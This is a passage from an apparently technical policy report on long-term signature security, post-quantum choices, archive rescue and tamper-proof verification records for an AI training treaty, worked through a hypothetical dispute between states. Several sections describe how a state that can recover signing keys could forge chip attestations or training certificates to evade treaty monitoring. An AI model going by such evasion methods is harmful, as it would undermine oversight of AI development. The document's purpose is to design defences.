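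They prove that the attacker's chance of success is at most the same sum of the services' chances of failure, multiplied by c, the number of hash values in a proof. The operator's proof has 27 hashes in its path and a few more for renewals, so c is about 32. In the earlier example with 65,536 authorities, this raises the limit from 2⁻¹¹² to 2⁻¹⁰⁷, so a large tree reduces security very little.

The exact limit matters much less than the assumption that no algorithm will be broken before its planned retirement. That assumption is already doubtful for the 256-bit curves, so an operator should avoid relying on a single post-quantum algorithm, however good its reputation.

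### Choosing between ML-DSA and SLH-DSA

ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, while SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. Dilly and Martina measured how long one ordinary computer took to issue a token with each, and how large the evidence record for a single file was.

| Algorithm of the token | Average time to issue | Evidence record | One record a day for a year |
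|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 35 ms | 10 KB | 4 MB |
| ML-DSA-44 | 5 ms | 24 KB | 9 MB |
| ML-DSA-65 | 7 ms | 31 KB | 11 MB |
| ML-DSA-87 | 7 ms | 40 KB | 15 MB |
| SLH-DSA-SHA2-128F | 152 ms | 97 KB | 35 MB |
| SLH-DSA-SHAKE-256F | 460 ms | 272 KB | 99 MB |

The two SLH-DSA versions have different security levels, so the difference in their speeds doesn't show which hash function is faster. SLH-DSA's slowness could determine the operator's choice if all 87.6 million reports had to be signed individually. With one root a day, even the largest version needs less than half a second and 272 KB, so the operator can choose based on security alone.

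Confidence in lattice cryptography weakened somewhat in 2026. In July, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a lattice signature scheme not yet in use. According to The Hacker News (2026), roughly 60 hours of work by the model cut the estimated number of operations needed to break HAWK-512 from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, a factor of about four trillion. The attack is still impractical, and Anthropic said it does not extend to lattice cryptography in general.

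The November result concerns ML-DSA more directly. For efficiency, ML-DSA uses module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) quotes a defender of these standards who argued in June that, at the sizes in use, no known attack used this structure to outperform attacks on lattices in general. In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure, but only for lattices far larger than those in use.

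A module lattice consists of k blocks, each of size n. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who reviewed the work, reports that for a fixed k, the computation the attack needs grows as n raised to a power proportional to log n. Ignoring constants and the effect of k, that is 2 to the power (log₂ n)². When n doubles from 256 to 512, this exponent rises from 64 to 81, whereas the exponent for the older attacks roughly doubles. Very large module lattices are therefore much weaker than cryptographers had thought.

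At n = 256, the new attack needs far more than 2⁶⁴ operations, because that figure omits enormous factors. CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest version of ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are already impractical. The standards also gain strength by increasing k while keeping n at 256, so their stronger versions don't have the larger n at which the new attack becomes efficient.

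The reviewers' advice differs slightly. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, tells organisations that already use ML-DSA to do nothing for now, since a hurried change could introduce mistakes. CIRG expects improvements to the attack in the near future, though perhaps none that affects the standards, and recommends the highest security level an application can support. It also encourages combining schemes that rely on different mathematics. Ryan's caution makes sense for a running service, but an archive can follow CIRG's advice with little extra storage, since moving from ML-DSA-44 to ML-DSA-87 adds about 17 KB per token.

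Another advantage of SLH-DSA for archives is that its security relies only on hash functions. The Merkle tree already relies on one, so the evidence fails if that function fails badly, whatever signature is on the token. An ML-DSA token also relies on another kind of mathematics that could fail. If the operator can afford only one post-quantum token, and a reliable authority offers both kinds, SLH-DSA is the better choice.

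Two tokens over the same root, one of each kind, are better still, provided that inspectors require both. This also protects against a faulty implementation of either algorithm. The largest versions of the two would together take about 114 MB a year. If the only available authority offers ML-DSA, however, the operator should not wait for another, because no practical attack on ML-DSA exists and the classical signatures underneath are at greater risk.

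### Re-signing after the break date

Now suppose the operator does nothing in 2028. In September 2035, fifteen months after the illustrative break date, it replaces 1.5 million reports from March 2027 with forgeries. In October it carefully follows all seven steps. Every forged signature passes the check in step 3, because the forger used the chips' real keys. The operator packages the forgeries with the genuine reports, builds the tree and obtains a genuine post-quantum token for the root.

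This evidence shows that the reports existed in October 2035, that their signatures were mathematically valid that day, and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't show that the chips signed the reports in 2027, because October 2035 is after the break. The token covers the 1.5 million forgeries in the same way as the year's 86.1 million other reports.

An inspector could easily miss that a report's first timestamp token came too late, because the evidence record still has a modern signature, complete certificates and a note for each report that its check succeeded. The inspector has to compare the date of the earliest token covering the report with the break date of the chip's signature. If that token came after the break, later ones cannot make up for it. Security company CENSUS's *Digitally signed documents in the quantum era* similarly advises banks to preserve old signatures with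 timestamps, because a fresh signature shows when someone re-signed a document but not who signed the original or when. CENSUS sells preservation systems, but the reasoning holds for any archive.

A late timestamp still has some value because it stops the archive from becoming weaker evidence. In the earlier calculation, q was the chance that a violator would have a full set of clean reports. That chance would probably rise as key recovery became easier. If the operator timestamps its archive when q is only 1%, a regulator who started with even odds can be about 99% confident that the operator complied, and later advances in key recovery won't reduce that confidence. If the operator waits until q is 50%, the regulator can be only about 67% confident.

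The operator's Intel quotes from 2027 are still worth preserving, even though someone may already have been able to recover P-256 keys by then. If the first attacks cost as much as the rumours suggest, few people could have forged those quotes by January 2028. The operator should timestamp them first, along with any RSA-signed verifier tokens that confirm them.

### What surviving copies can rescue

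After the break, rescuing old records depends on evidence that left the operator's control beforehand. The most valuable evidence could be as small as a single hash. Suppose the operator ended 2029 with a usage log of 263 million entries, linked by Kao's hash chain, and an accountant printed the chain's 32-byte tip in an audit report that several customers received. In 2035 an inspector can recompute the chain from the log and compare the result with the printed tip. A match shows that no entry has changed since the report was printed, even if anyone can now forge the signatures.

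If one entry in a chain is lost, the inspector can no longer verify the entries before it against the tip. Suppose the operator has lost entry 200 million. The inspector can still work back from the tip to entry 200,000,001, whose link field gives the chain value for the lost entry, but can't connect that value to the 199,999,999 earlier entries without the lost entry itself. In a Merkle tree, each entry has its own path, so losing one leaves the proofs for the others intact, as long as the hashes in the tree survive.

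Unlike a hash, a complete copy can restore reports that the operator has changed or deleted. An inspector would hash the reports in an outside backup from 2028, compare them with the operator's archive and sort them into reports that match, conflict or appear in only one place. Matching reports are as trustworthy as the outside company's account of how it stored the backup. Where the copies conflict, the inspector should keep both, since both signatures will be valid and the reason for the difference may emerge later.

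A small, well-chosen sample can support conclusions about the whole archive. Suppose that during March 2027 the regulator picked 1% of all chip-hours at random, choosing only after each hour had passed, then demanded the reports at once and kept them. The month had 7.44 million chip-hours, so the sample would contain about 74,400 reports and take up 88 megabytes. At the time, the operator could neither forge a report nor predict which chip-hours the regulator would choose.

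If the operator ran forbidden firmware for v chip-hours, the chance that the sample includes none of them is 0.99ᵛ. For 100 chip-hours it is 37%, and for 500 it is 0.7%. The violation in the earlier disputes covered about 1.5 million chip-hours, so a sample with no bad reports would practically rule it out. The regulator could rely on this in 2035 even if it gave the operator's own archive no weight, as long as it could show how it had stored the sample. A sample chosen by the operator would be much weaker evidence, because the operator could have picked hours when it was following the rules.

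Some organisations can also issue new signed statements based on their old records. A verification service that kept its results from 2027 could sign them in 2035 with a post-quantum key. A manufacturer could do the same for its original list of chip certificates, which would expose false certificates. The new signature shows who now vouches for the old files, but it isn't by itself evidence about 2027. An inspector can ask how that organisation kept the files. The verification service's signature is stronger evidence than the operator's signature on its own archive, because the service usually has less to gain from changing the results.

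Many reports will match no record held outside the operator's archive. If only the operator held a chip report, and anyone can now recover the key that signed it, no later signature can restore the lost evidence of its date. The operator should still keep and timestamp such reports, because other evidence may turn up and a timestamp rules out further changes. It should put them in a separate tree from the rescued reports, with a signed description of where each group came from, so that an inspector does not take a shared timestamp date as evidence that both groups are equally reliable.

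## What follows for records kept to verify an AI treaty?

A national regulator can order an operator to lodge hashes with an outside party and fine it for refusing. States that sign an AI treaty may have no authority above them, and each will suspect the other of tampering with the records. The same problem arose in nuclear arms control. In 1988 Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, described a solution in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. Simmons calls the inspected state the host, the inspecting state the monitor, and third parties who have to judge between them arbiters.

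### What each side needs from the data

Simmons assumes that both states will cheat if they can. The host must not be able to alter the data, the monitor must not be able to invent any, and an arbiter must have good reason to believe the result. Simmons also requires that no party acting alone can weaken the others' confidence in the data.

The solution combines two or more authentication channels, so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. All the parties would have to cooperate to produce an undetectable forgery. In a simple modern version, a sealed sensor contains one signing device from the host state and one from the monitoring state, and both devices sign every reading. Neither the host nor the monitor can then alter or invent a reading without the other's key.

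If the devices use ECDSA or RSA, a state that can recover keys no longer needs the other's cooperation.

| Who can recover the keys | Can the host alter old data? | Can the monitor invent old data? | Are the signatures enough for an arbiter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No | No | Yes |
| The host | Yes | No | No |
| The monitor | No | Yes | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes | No |

The fourth requirement can fail even if nobody forges anything. A state that expects to lose a dispute could publish a working method for recovering private keys, and every old signature would become weaker evidence, including those the other state was relying on.

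The ability to recover signing keys does more damage if only the host knows about it. An arbiter who knows that the keys are recoverable will ignore the signatures and look for other evidence, but one who doesn't know will trust the records of a host that can forge them as much as those of a host that can't. The monitor might have discovered the method too, but it could hardly say so without revealing its own capability.

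Such a lead is more likely under an AI treaty than under a nuclear treaty. The most important members of an AI treaty would be the states with the strongest AI developers, and Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses of December 2026 while testing unreleased models. A state that secretly trained a more capable model than the treaty allowed might use it to work out how to forge its training records.

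### What the AI proposals would record

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit made an early proposal for verifying compliance with rules on AI training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) credits it with several ideas and develops them further. Chips would securely log values during training, and inspectors would later re-run random segments to check whether the results matched. Secure storage on the chip would make it harder for a developer to hide part of the log.

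In one approach that Baker and colleagues describe, chips sign "workload certificates". A certificate might confirm that particular code and data produced a particular model. Each chip would keep a secure count of the certificates it had made, so that inspectors could detect missing ones. Inspectors could also add up the computation that the certificates account for and compare it with what the chips could have done in the same period.

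These certificates are attestation reports with more content, so anyone who recovers a chip's key can forge them. Baker and colleagues warn that makers usually cannot repair flaws in a chip's hardware after manufacture, and they estimate that replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. States could face the same cost if the chips' signature algorithm is fixed in hardware.

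Baker and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive material, such as users' prompts, only briefly to protect it, "perhaps days", especially if inspectors find no discrepancies. Elsewhere they suggest saving programs securely so that inspectors can analyse them again once methods have improved. Only the second policy would help an arbiter in a dispute ten years later. The research challenges they single out include chip design, network taps, sensors and trials by hostile testers, but not the lifetime of signatures.

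Other proposals monitor the network instead of the chip. In 2025 Ben Harack and co-authors introduced "digital perimeters", which commit a data centre to a record of its traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) builds on that idea. A device at the edge of the data centre hashes everything that enters or leaves. An optical splitter, which only divides a beam of light, gives the inspected state a copy of what goes to the inspector, so the state can check that the inspector receives only hashes. Both sides receive each hash at almost the same moment and can record the time.

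The inspector can later pick any hash and demand the data behind it. If the state has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of exposing this. The data go to a separate facility that checks them without showing them to the inspector.

The inspected state has to keep the data for as long as the agreement requires. For 100,000 chips answering users' questions at full speed, Cankaya and colleagues estimate an upper limit of 1,260 petabytes of data a year, which would fill about €22.5 million of hard drives. Ten years of data would need about €225 million of drives, not counting replacements for drives that fail. They expect real systems to need far less, because their estimate assumes very wasteful storage.

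Cankaya and colleagues do not discuss how long signatures last, but their design depends less on signatures than workload certificates do, because the inspector has the hashes from the start. But only the inspector and the inspected state hold the hashes, so if their lists differ in a late dispute, an arbiter cannot tell which of them changed its list.

Most of the equipment for verifying an AI treaty does not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty needs most, including meters built into chips and proofs of how a developer trained a model, are still in research and development. So designers can still choose a post-quantum signature before anyone installs millions of devices.

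Some proposals have a narrower scope. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on showing that known chips are not running large training jobs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) separates an agreement's technical mechanisms from its rules and from the institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and covers only the mechanisms. Engineers and diplomats could easily leave the problem of ageing signatures to each other, because the flaw is technical but the harm comes years later, in a dispute.

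### How nuclear monitoring signs its data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of stations that listen for nuclear explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. While the network was being planned, Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended that treaties with many members use public-key authentication, which lets every member check the data without receiving a key that could also forge them.

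Miljanovic Tamarit (2019) reports that the CTBTO added ECDSA as an option in its standard station software, with separate hardware modules to hold the keys. According to the CTBTO, more than 100 monitoring sites use this software. The notice for *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* shows that in April 2026 the organisation was still training station staff to generate key pairs and install certificates.

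The stations send their data to a computer centre in Vienna, which passes them on to the treaty's signatories, as Sudakov, Graham and colleagues describe in *Disaster Recovery in the CTBTO*. This sharing may protect old data better than the signatures do. A forged seismic recording from 2027 would conflict with the copies in other countries' archives, if those countries had kept them. An explosion also reaches many stations at once, and scientists outside the network may record it, whereas a training run inside one building leaves much weaker traces elsewhere.

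Crawford and Chadwick, in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, describe a similar, unnamed monitoring network for states that distrust each other. The network's designers began work in 1999 and wanted several people to approve each station's certificate, so that no one person could add a false station. They considered splitting the signing key among the participants. However, several member states wanted DSA, an older relative of ECDSA, partly because it could sign data but not encrypt it, at a time when governments were worried about exporting encryption. No practical method of splitting a DSA key existed, so the designers relied on an office procedure for the approvals instead. A forger who recovers the certificate authority's key can skip that procedure.

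The same network reserved 40 bytes for the signature in each block of streamed data, which is too few even for a 64-byte P-256 signature, let alone a post-quantum one. Designers of an AI treaty's record formats should allow signatures of any length.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites under agreements called safeguards. In 2021 researchers at Argonne and Sandia checked every data-security rule the agency had published against what a quantum computer could break. *Quantum Information Science And Its Implications For International Safeguards* (Gariazzo, Poczatek and colleagues, 2021) made recommendations for historical data as well as current and future data, so specialists had noticed the problem of old records by then. Neither the IAEA nor the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization appears to have published a plan for moving to post-quantum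 signatures.

One alternative to signatures is a message authentication code, a hash computed from the data and a secret key. The sensor and the monitor share the key, and the monitor checks the data by recomputing the code. A forger has no public key from which to compute the secret, so a quantum computer would help very little. But anyone who can check such a code can also make one, so the monitor could invent data. *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, by Mukhortova and Afonin, compares these codes with ECDSA for nuclear test-ban inspections and suggests codes for large volumes of routine data and signatures for critical evidence. If those signatures were ECDSA, the most important evidence would have the weaker protection after the break date.

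Joining channels as Simmons did would remove part of this difficulty. A sensor could share a different key with each of the host, the monitor and the arbiter, and attach three codes to each record, one made with each key. Neither state could then forge a record that the arbiter would accept. The arbiter would have to keep its keys secret for ten years, though, so this would work best as a backup.

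*Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes another device, the Red Box, which uses both kinds of key. It checks that data came from genuine monitoring equipment, signs them and sends them to the host. The host can remove sensitive parts before passing the rest to the monitor, who can still verify that the rest is authentic. If the device's public-key signature is classical, the monitor can no longer rely on it after the break date, because the host could then replace parts of the data instead of only removing them.

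### A dispute over a training run ten years earlier

Suppose two states, Ostra and Verin, agree that from January 2027 no training run may use more than 10²⁶ operations without a joint safety review. Ostra has a data centre with 100,000 chips, which together perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ useful operations a day. It declares three training runs of 28 days each, starting on 1 March, 29 March and 26 April 2027. Each uses about 9.7 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the limit.

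In May 2037 Verin accuses Ostra of splitting a single training run into three. A model consists of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. If the second run started from the first run's final weights, and the third from the second's, then Ostra carried out one run of 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly three times the limit.

The certificate the chips signed at the start of each run would settle the matter, because it contains the hash of the starting weights. Verin's device countersigned each certificate and sent Verin a copy. All the signatures use P-384, and the break date is again 1 June 2034.

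#### With signatures alone

Ostra presents a certificate for 29 March 2027 that shows new, random starting weights. Verin's certificate for the same run shows starting weights whose hash matches that of the first run's final weights. Both certificates carry valid signatures from Ostra's chips and from Verin's device. By 2037 either state could have recovered all the keys and written its own version.

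Ostra might offer to let the arbiter re-run random segments of the second training run, but ten years later this would prove little. Baker and colleagues rely partly on accounting for everything a state's chips do, which limits the computation it can use to fake a run. But if Ostra's data centre is ten times as fast in 2037, it can train a new model from random weights on the old data in less than three days. The arbiter could reproduce that run's complete history, and inspectors could expose it only by noticing those three days of undeclared computing. The arbiter would have to decide the case by which side has the burden of proof.

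If Ostra alone can recover keys and the arbiter still trusts P-384, the outcome is worse for Verin. To the arbiter, the same chips and the same device appear to have signed two contradictory certificates. The natural explanation is faulty equipment, so the arbiter dismisses a true accusation.

#### With hashes exchanged every day

Now suppose that the treaty also required a daily exchange, which on 29 March 2027 went as follows:

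1. Ostra built a Merkle tree over the hashes of the day's certificates and logs. Verin had received the same hashes and computed the root independently.
2. The two states compared their roots. If the roots had differed, inspectors could have examined the equipment the next day.
3. Both states sent the root to a neutral body, which returned a dated receipt with a post-quantum signature.
4. All three stored the root, and the two states also stored the hashes beneath it.

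In 2037 the arbiter asks all three for their copies and then hashes the two rival certificates. Only the genuine one leads to the root from 29 March 2027. Ostra broke the treaty if that certificate is Verin's, and the accusation is false if it is Ostra's. Recovering signing keys helps neither state, because no key can make a new certificate fit an old root.

The three copies of the root might not match, so the arbiter needs a way of dealing with each combination.

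| Roots on file for 29 March 2027 | What the arbiter can conclude |
|---|---|
| All three match | The root is genuine |
| Ostra's and Verin's match, the neutral body's differs | The root on which the two states agree is genuine, since rivals rarely have a reason to agree on a false one |
| The neutral body's matches one state's | That root is probably genuine, if the body was independent of that state |
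| All three differ | The roots settle nothing |

The third row shows why two copies are not enough. Without the neutral body, Ostra could alter its root in 2037, and the arbiter would have only the two states' conflicting copies to compare. The neutral body could itself take sides or be broken into, so it should also give the roots to outside witnesses.

The daily exchange covers only what the chips recorded. If Ostra carried out the forbidden run in a hidden data centre, the tree would contain no record of it. Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centres as a separate problem and look to chip tracking, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

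### Keeping the records secret

In Simmons's scheme, nobody has to keep any of the data secret from the other parties, but a training log may reveal commercial or military secrets. Exchanging hashes instead of the log may not protect those secrets. Although nobody can run a hash function backwards, an inspector can hash likely guesses and compare the results with the hashes received.

Suppose Verin wants to know which published AI model Ostra's army uses, and one certificate contains the plain hash of that model. Verin downloads 5,000 published models of 100 gigabytes each and hashes them all. At one gigabyte a second, a single computer can hash them in less than six days. If one of the hashes matches the one in the certificate, Verin knows which model the army uses.

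Cankaya and colleagues examine the same attack on chatbot traffic. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If each hash covers a single token in a standard wrapper, an inspector can work out every answer from a table of 200,000 hashes. In a month, a specialised chip that makes 200 trillion guesses a second could test every three-token sequence and about a third of all four-token sequences. If only about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each step, it could test every six-token sequence and about half of all seven-token sequences. They therefore recommend putting at least ten tokens into each message, or computing each hash over many messages.

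Ten tokens with 1,000 plausible choices each would take that chip about 160 million years to search. But the inspector can keep the hashes, and if a better language model in 2037 narrows the choice to 100 tokens at each step, the search will take six days. Hashing 100 messages together removes this danger for long conversations, but a short log entry may still be guessable because it may contain only one or two facts that the inspector doesn't already know.

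#### Commitments that hide their content permanently

A commitment is a safer way to deposit such an entry. *PROPYLA* (Geihs, Karvelas and colleagues, 2018) compares a commitment to a sealed envelope. The commitment must be hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about its content, and binding, meaning the person who made it cannot later open it to show something else.

A simple commitment to an entry m uses a long random number r, which the state keeps secret:

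c = H(r ‖ m)

To open the commitment, the state reveals r and m, and anyone can recompute c. A guesser has to guess r as well as the entry. If r has 512 bits and the hash has 256, about 2²⁵⁶ values of r give the same c for every possible entry. As long as the hash function behaves like a random one, even a guesser with unlimited computing power could not tell which entry is the right one.

Some commitments hide their content permanently but stop binding at the break date. The Pedersen commitment, which dates from 1991, uses two public points G and K on an elliptic curve:

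C = [m]G + [r]K

For any other entry m′ there is exactly one r′ that gives the same C, so C reveals nothing about m. The commitment is binding only while nobody knows the number t for which K = [t]G. A state that can recover ECDSA keys on this curve can also compute t. It can then open its old commitment to any m′ it likes by choosing

r′ = r + (m − m′) × t⁻¹ mod n

Ostra could use this in 2037 to open an envelope from 2027 and show a different starting model. The deposited value C would still match, and the neutral body's receipt would still be genuine. A treaty should therefore use commitments whose binding relies on hash functions.

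States can strengthen a commitment's binding later, but not its secrecy. As Geihs and Buchmann write in *ELSA* (2018), no later repair can protect encrypted data that an attacker has already copied. The same is true of plain hashes that another state already has. A treaty therefore has to use commitments that hide their contents permanently, starting with the first deposit.

#### ELSA and PROPYLA

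ELSA is a storage system designed to keep large collections of small records secret and verifiable for decades. It makes a permanently hiding commitment to each record, combines the commitments in a hash tree and obtains one timestamp for the root. The owner can open one record for an inspector without revealing anything about the others.

A separate service stores the commitments and timestamps. It can renew the timestamps without seeing the data, so a neutral body could run it for two states that don't trust that body with secrets. If the commitments start to weaken, the state that made them has to make new ones, because nobody else knows the contents.

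Secret sharing splits the data and the random numbers among several custodians, so that a chosen number of them can rebuild the files together but any smaller group learns nothing. The custodians periodically replace their shares with new ones that do not combine with the old, so an attacker who breaks into one custodian this year and another in five years cannot use the two shares together.

Geihs and Buchmann tested ELSA with 12,000 ten-kilobyte records over a simulated 100 years and compared it with LINCOS, an earlier system that timestamps every record separately.

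| Measurement | LINCOS | ELSA |
|---|---|---|
| One renewal of the timestamps for about 12,000 records | 21.9 minutes | 0.34 seconds |
| Commitments and timestamps after 100 years | 1.75 GB | 17 MB |
| Storage at each custodian | 559 MB | 748 MB |

ELSA finished the whole test 17 times faster. A large data centre would produce far more than 12,000 records, but adding records to each batch would not increase the number of timestamps.

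PROPYLA also hides which records the owner reads and when. Geihs and colleagues give the example of a genome database, where the locations someone looks up may reveal which condition worries them. Similarly, a custodian might notice Ostra rereading its logs from one week in March 2027 and guess that something had gone wrong then. PROPYLA prevents this by moving records to new places whenever the owner reads one. Each time, the owner also makes a new commitment covering the old commitment and its timestamp, so the evidence stays connected even though an observer cannot follow the moves.

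This takes extra computing and communication, and in most treaty disputes the inspector asks for particular records openly. ELSA's design is therefore the better starting point. PROPYLA's additions are useful for archives where the pattern of reading must also stay secret.

But both states may be unwilling to give custodians shares of their training logs, since enough custodians acting together could read them. Ostra could instead store its logs itself at several sites and deposit only the commitments. Verin would then never receive the certificate of 29 March 2027. When Verin made its accusation, Ostra would have to open two entries, the first run's final weights and the second run's starting weights, inside a facility that reports only whether they match. Ostra could refuse or say that it had lost the data, so the treaty has to specify what happens in either case.

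### What the treaty should say

The duty to deposit should begin on the treaty's first day, even if the inspection equipment is not ready, because software can hash existing logs and chip reports long before anyone builds meters into chips. Each state would send a daily root, along with the number of records it covers, to the other state and the neutral body within 24 hours. A record deposited on time cannot be backdated by more than a day, even if its signature algorithm is later broken. The treaty should also require post-quantum signatures on new records as soon as the equipment can produce them, because deposits cannot be used to detect a report forged on the day it is due.

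The Space Review's *Who will believe the space logs in 2040?* proposes a similar system for satellite records. Operators would link their logs by hash and seal a summary with SLH-DSA, perhaps once a year. For a treaty between rivals, a year is too long because it would leave up to twelve months of records without outside support. A state that sealed its own summaries could also put a false date on them. Daily deposits with a neutral body would shorten the gap to a day and prevent false dating, at almost no extra cost.

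Each state would have to keep the underlying data and random numbers for as long as another member can bring a complaint. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive data for days, but if complaints can be brought for ten years, that would work only for data that no later complaint could depend on. Storing only a sample of the data could reduce the burden. They suggest that the inspector choose the sample from a list of hashes, without seeing the contents.

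Renewal needs a named party and a fixed timetable. The neutral body could renew timestamps every few years, and each state would have to make new commitments when the members decide that a hash function is weakening. Renewal preserves the chain of custody because it adds new signatures to the old ones. The objection in The Space Review, that nobody can re-sign decades of old records without breaking that chain, would apply if the new signatures replaced the old ones.

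The treaty also needs a cutoff date for classical signatures on records that nobody deposited. After the cutoff, an arbiter would give such a signature no weight, whatever date the record carries. A treaty that starts in 2027 should set the cutoff for P-256 and Ed25519 at its first day, and its members might choose 1 January 2030 for P-384 and RSA. With a fixed date, the arbiter does not have to decide when each scheme was broken, which the states' intelligence agencies may know but will not discuss.

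Any member should be able to bring the cutoff forward at a month's notice without giving a reason, since the reason may be secret. Holders of genuine records could deposit them during that month, but a forger with a secret lead could also deposit forgeries, so the arbiter should treat late deposits as weaker evidence than those made on time.

A strict cutoff would harm whistleblowers, whom Baker and colleagues count among the most readily available means of verification. An engineer who kept a genuine certificate from 2027 and came forward in 2037 would have only its signature to show that it was genuine. The neutral body should therefore accept commitments from individuals, anonymously if they wish. The engineer could then deposit a commitment to the certificate in 2027 without revealing anything, and decide years later whether to disclose the certificate.

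The last term is a rule for disputed records. One possible version is:

| Condition of the record | How the arbiter treats it |
|---|---|
| It matches a root deposited on time | No member may dispute its date or wording, though any member may argue that it was false when made |
| It conflicts with a record that matches such a root | The arbiter rejects it |
| A state will not or cannot open its own commitment | The arbiter may assume that the content was unfavourable to that state, unless the state reported the loss before the dispute began |
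| Nobody deposited it before the cutoff | Its signature counts for nothing, and other evidence has to support it |

The third line is severe, because honest states can lose data to fires and disk failures. But without it, a state that had broken the treaty could delete the data and keep the benefit of the doubt. A duty to report losses promptly gives honest states a way to account for missing data, and a state that reports many losses from the same month will attract attention long before 2037.

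Some disputes will remain open under any rule. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings with increasingly forceful steps, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, more intrusive inspection and a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips. Shutting down chips in 2037 would not undo a training run that ended in 2027, so an old case would depend more on the earlier steps and on a standing commission of experts, which arms control studies recommend for settling ambiguities. Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties, which would discourage a state from committing several violations that are each slightly too doubtful to prove.
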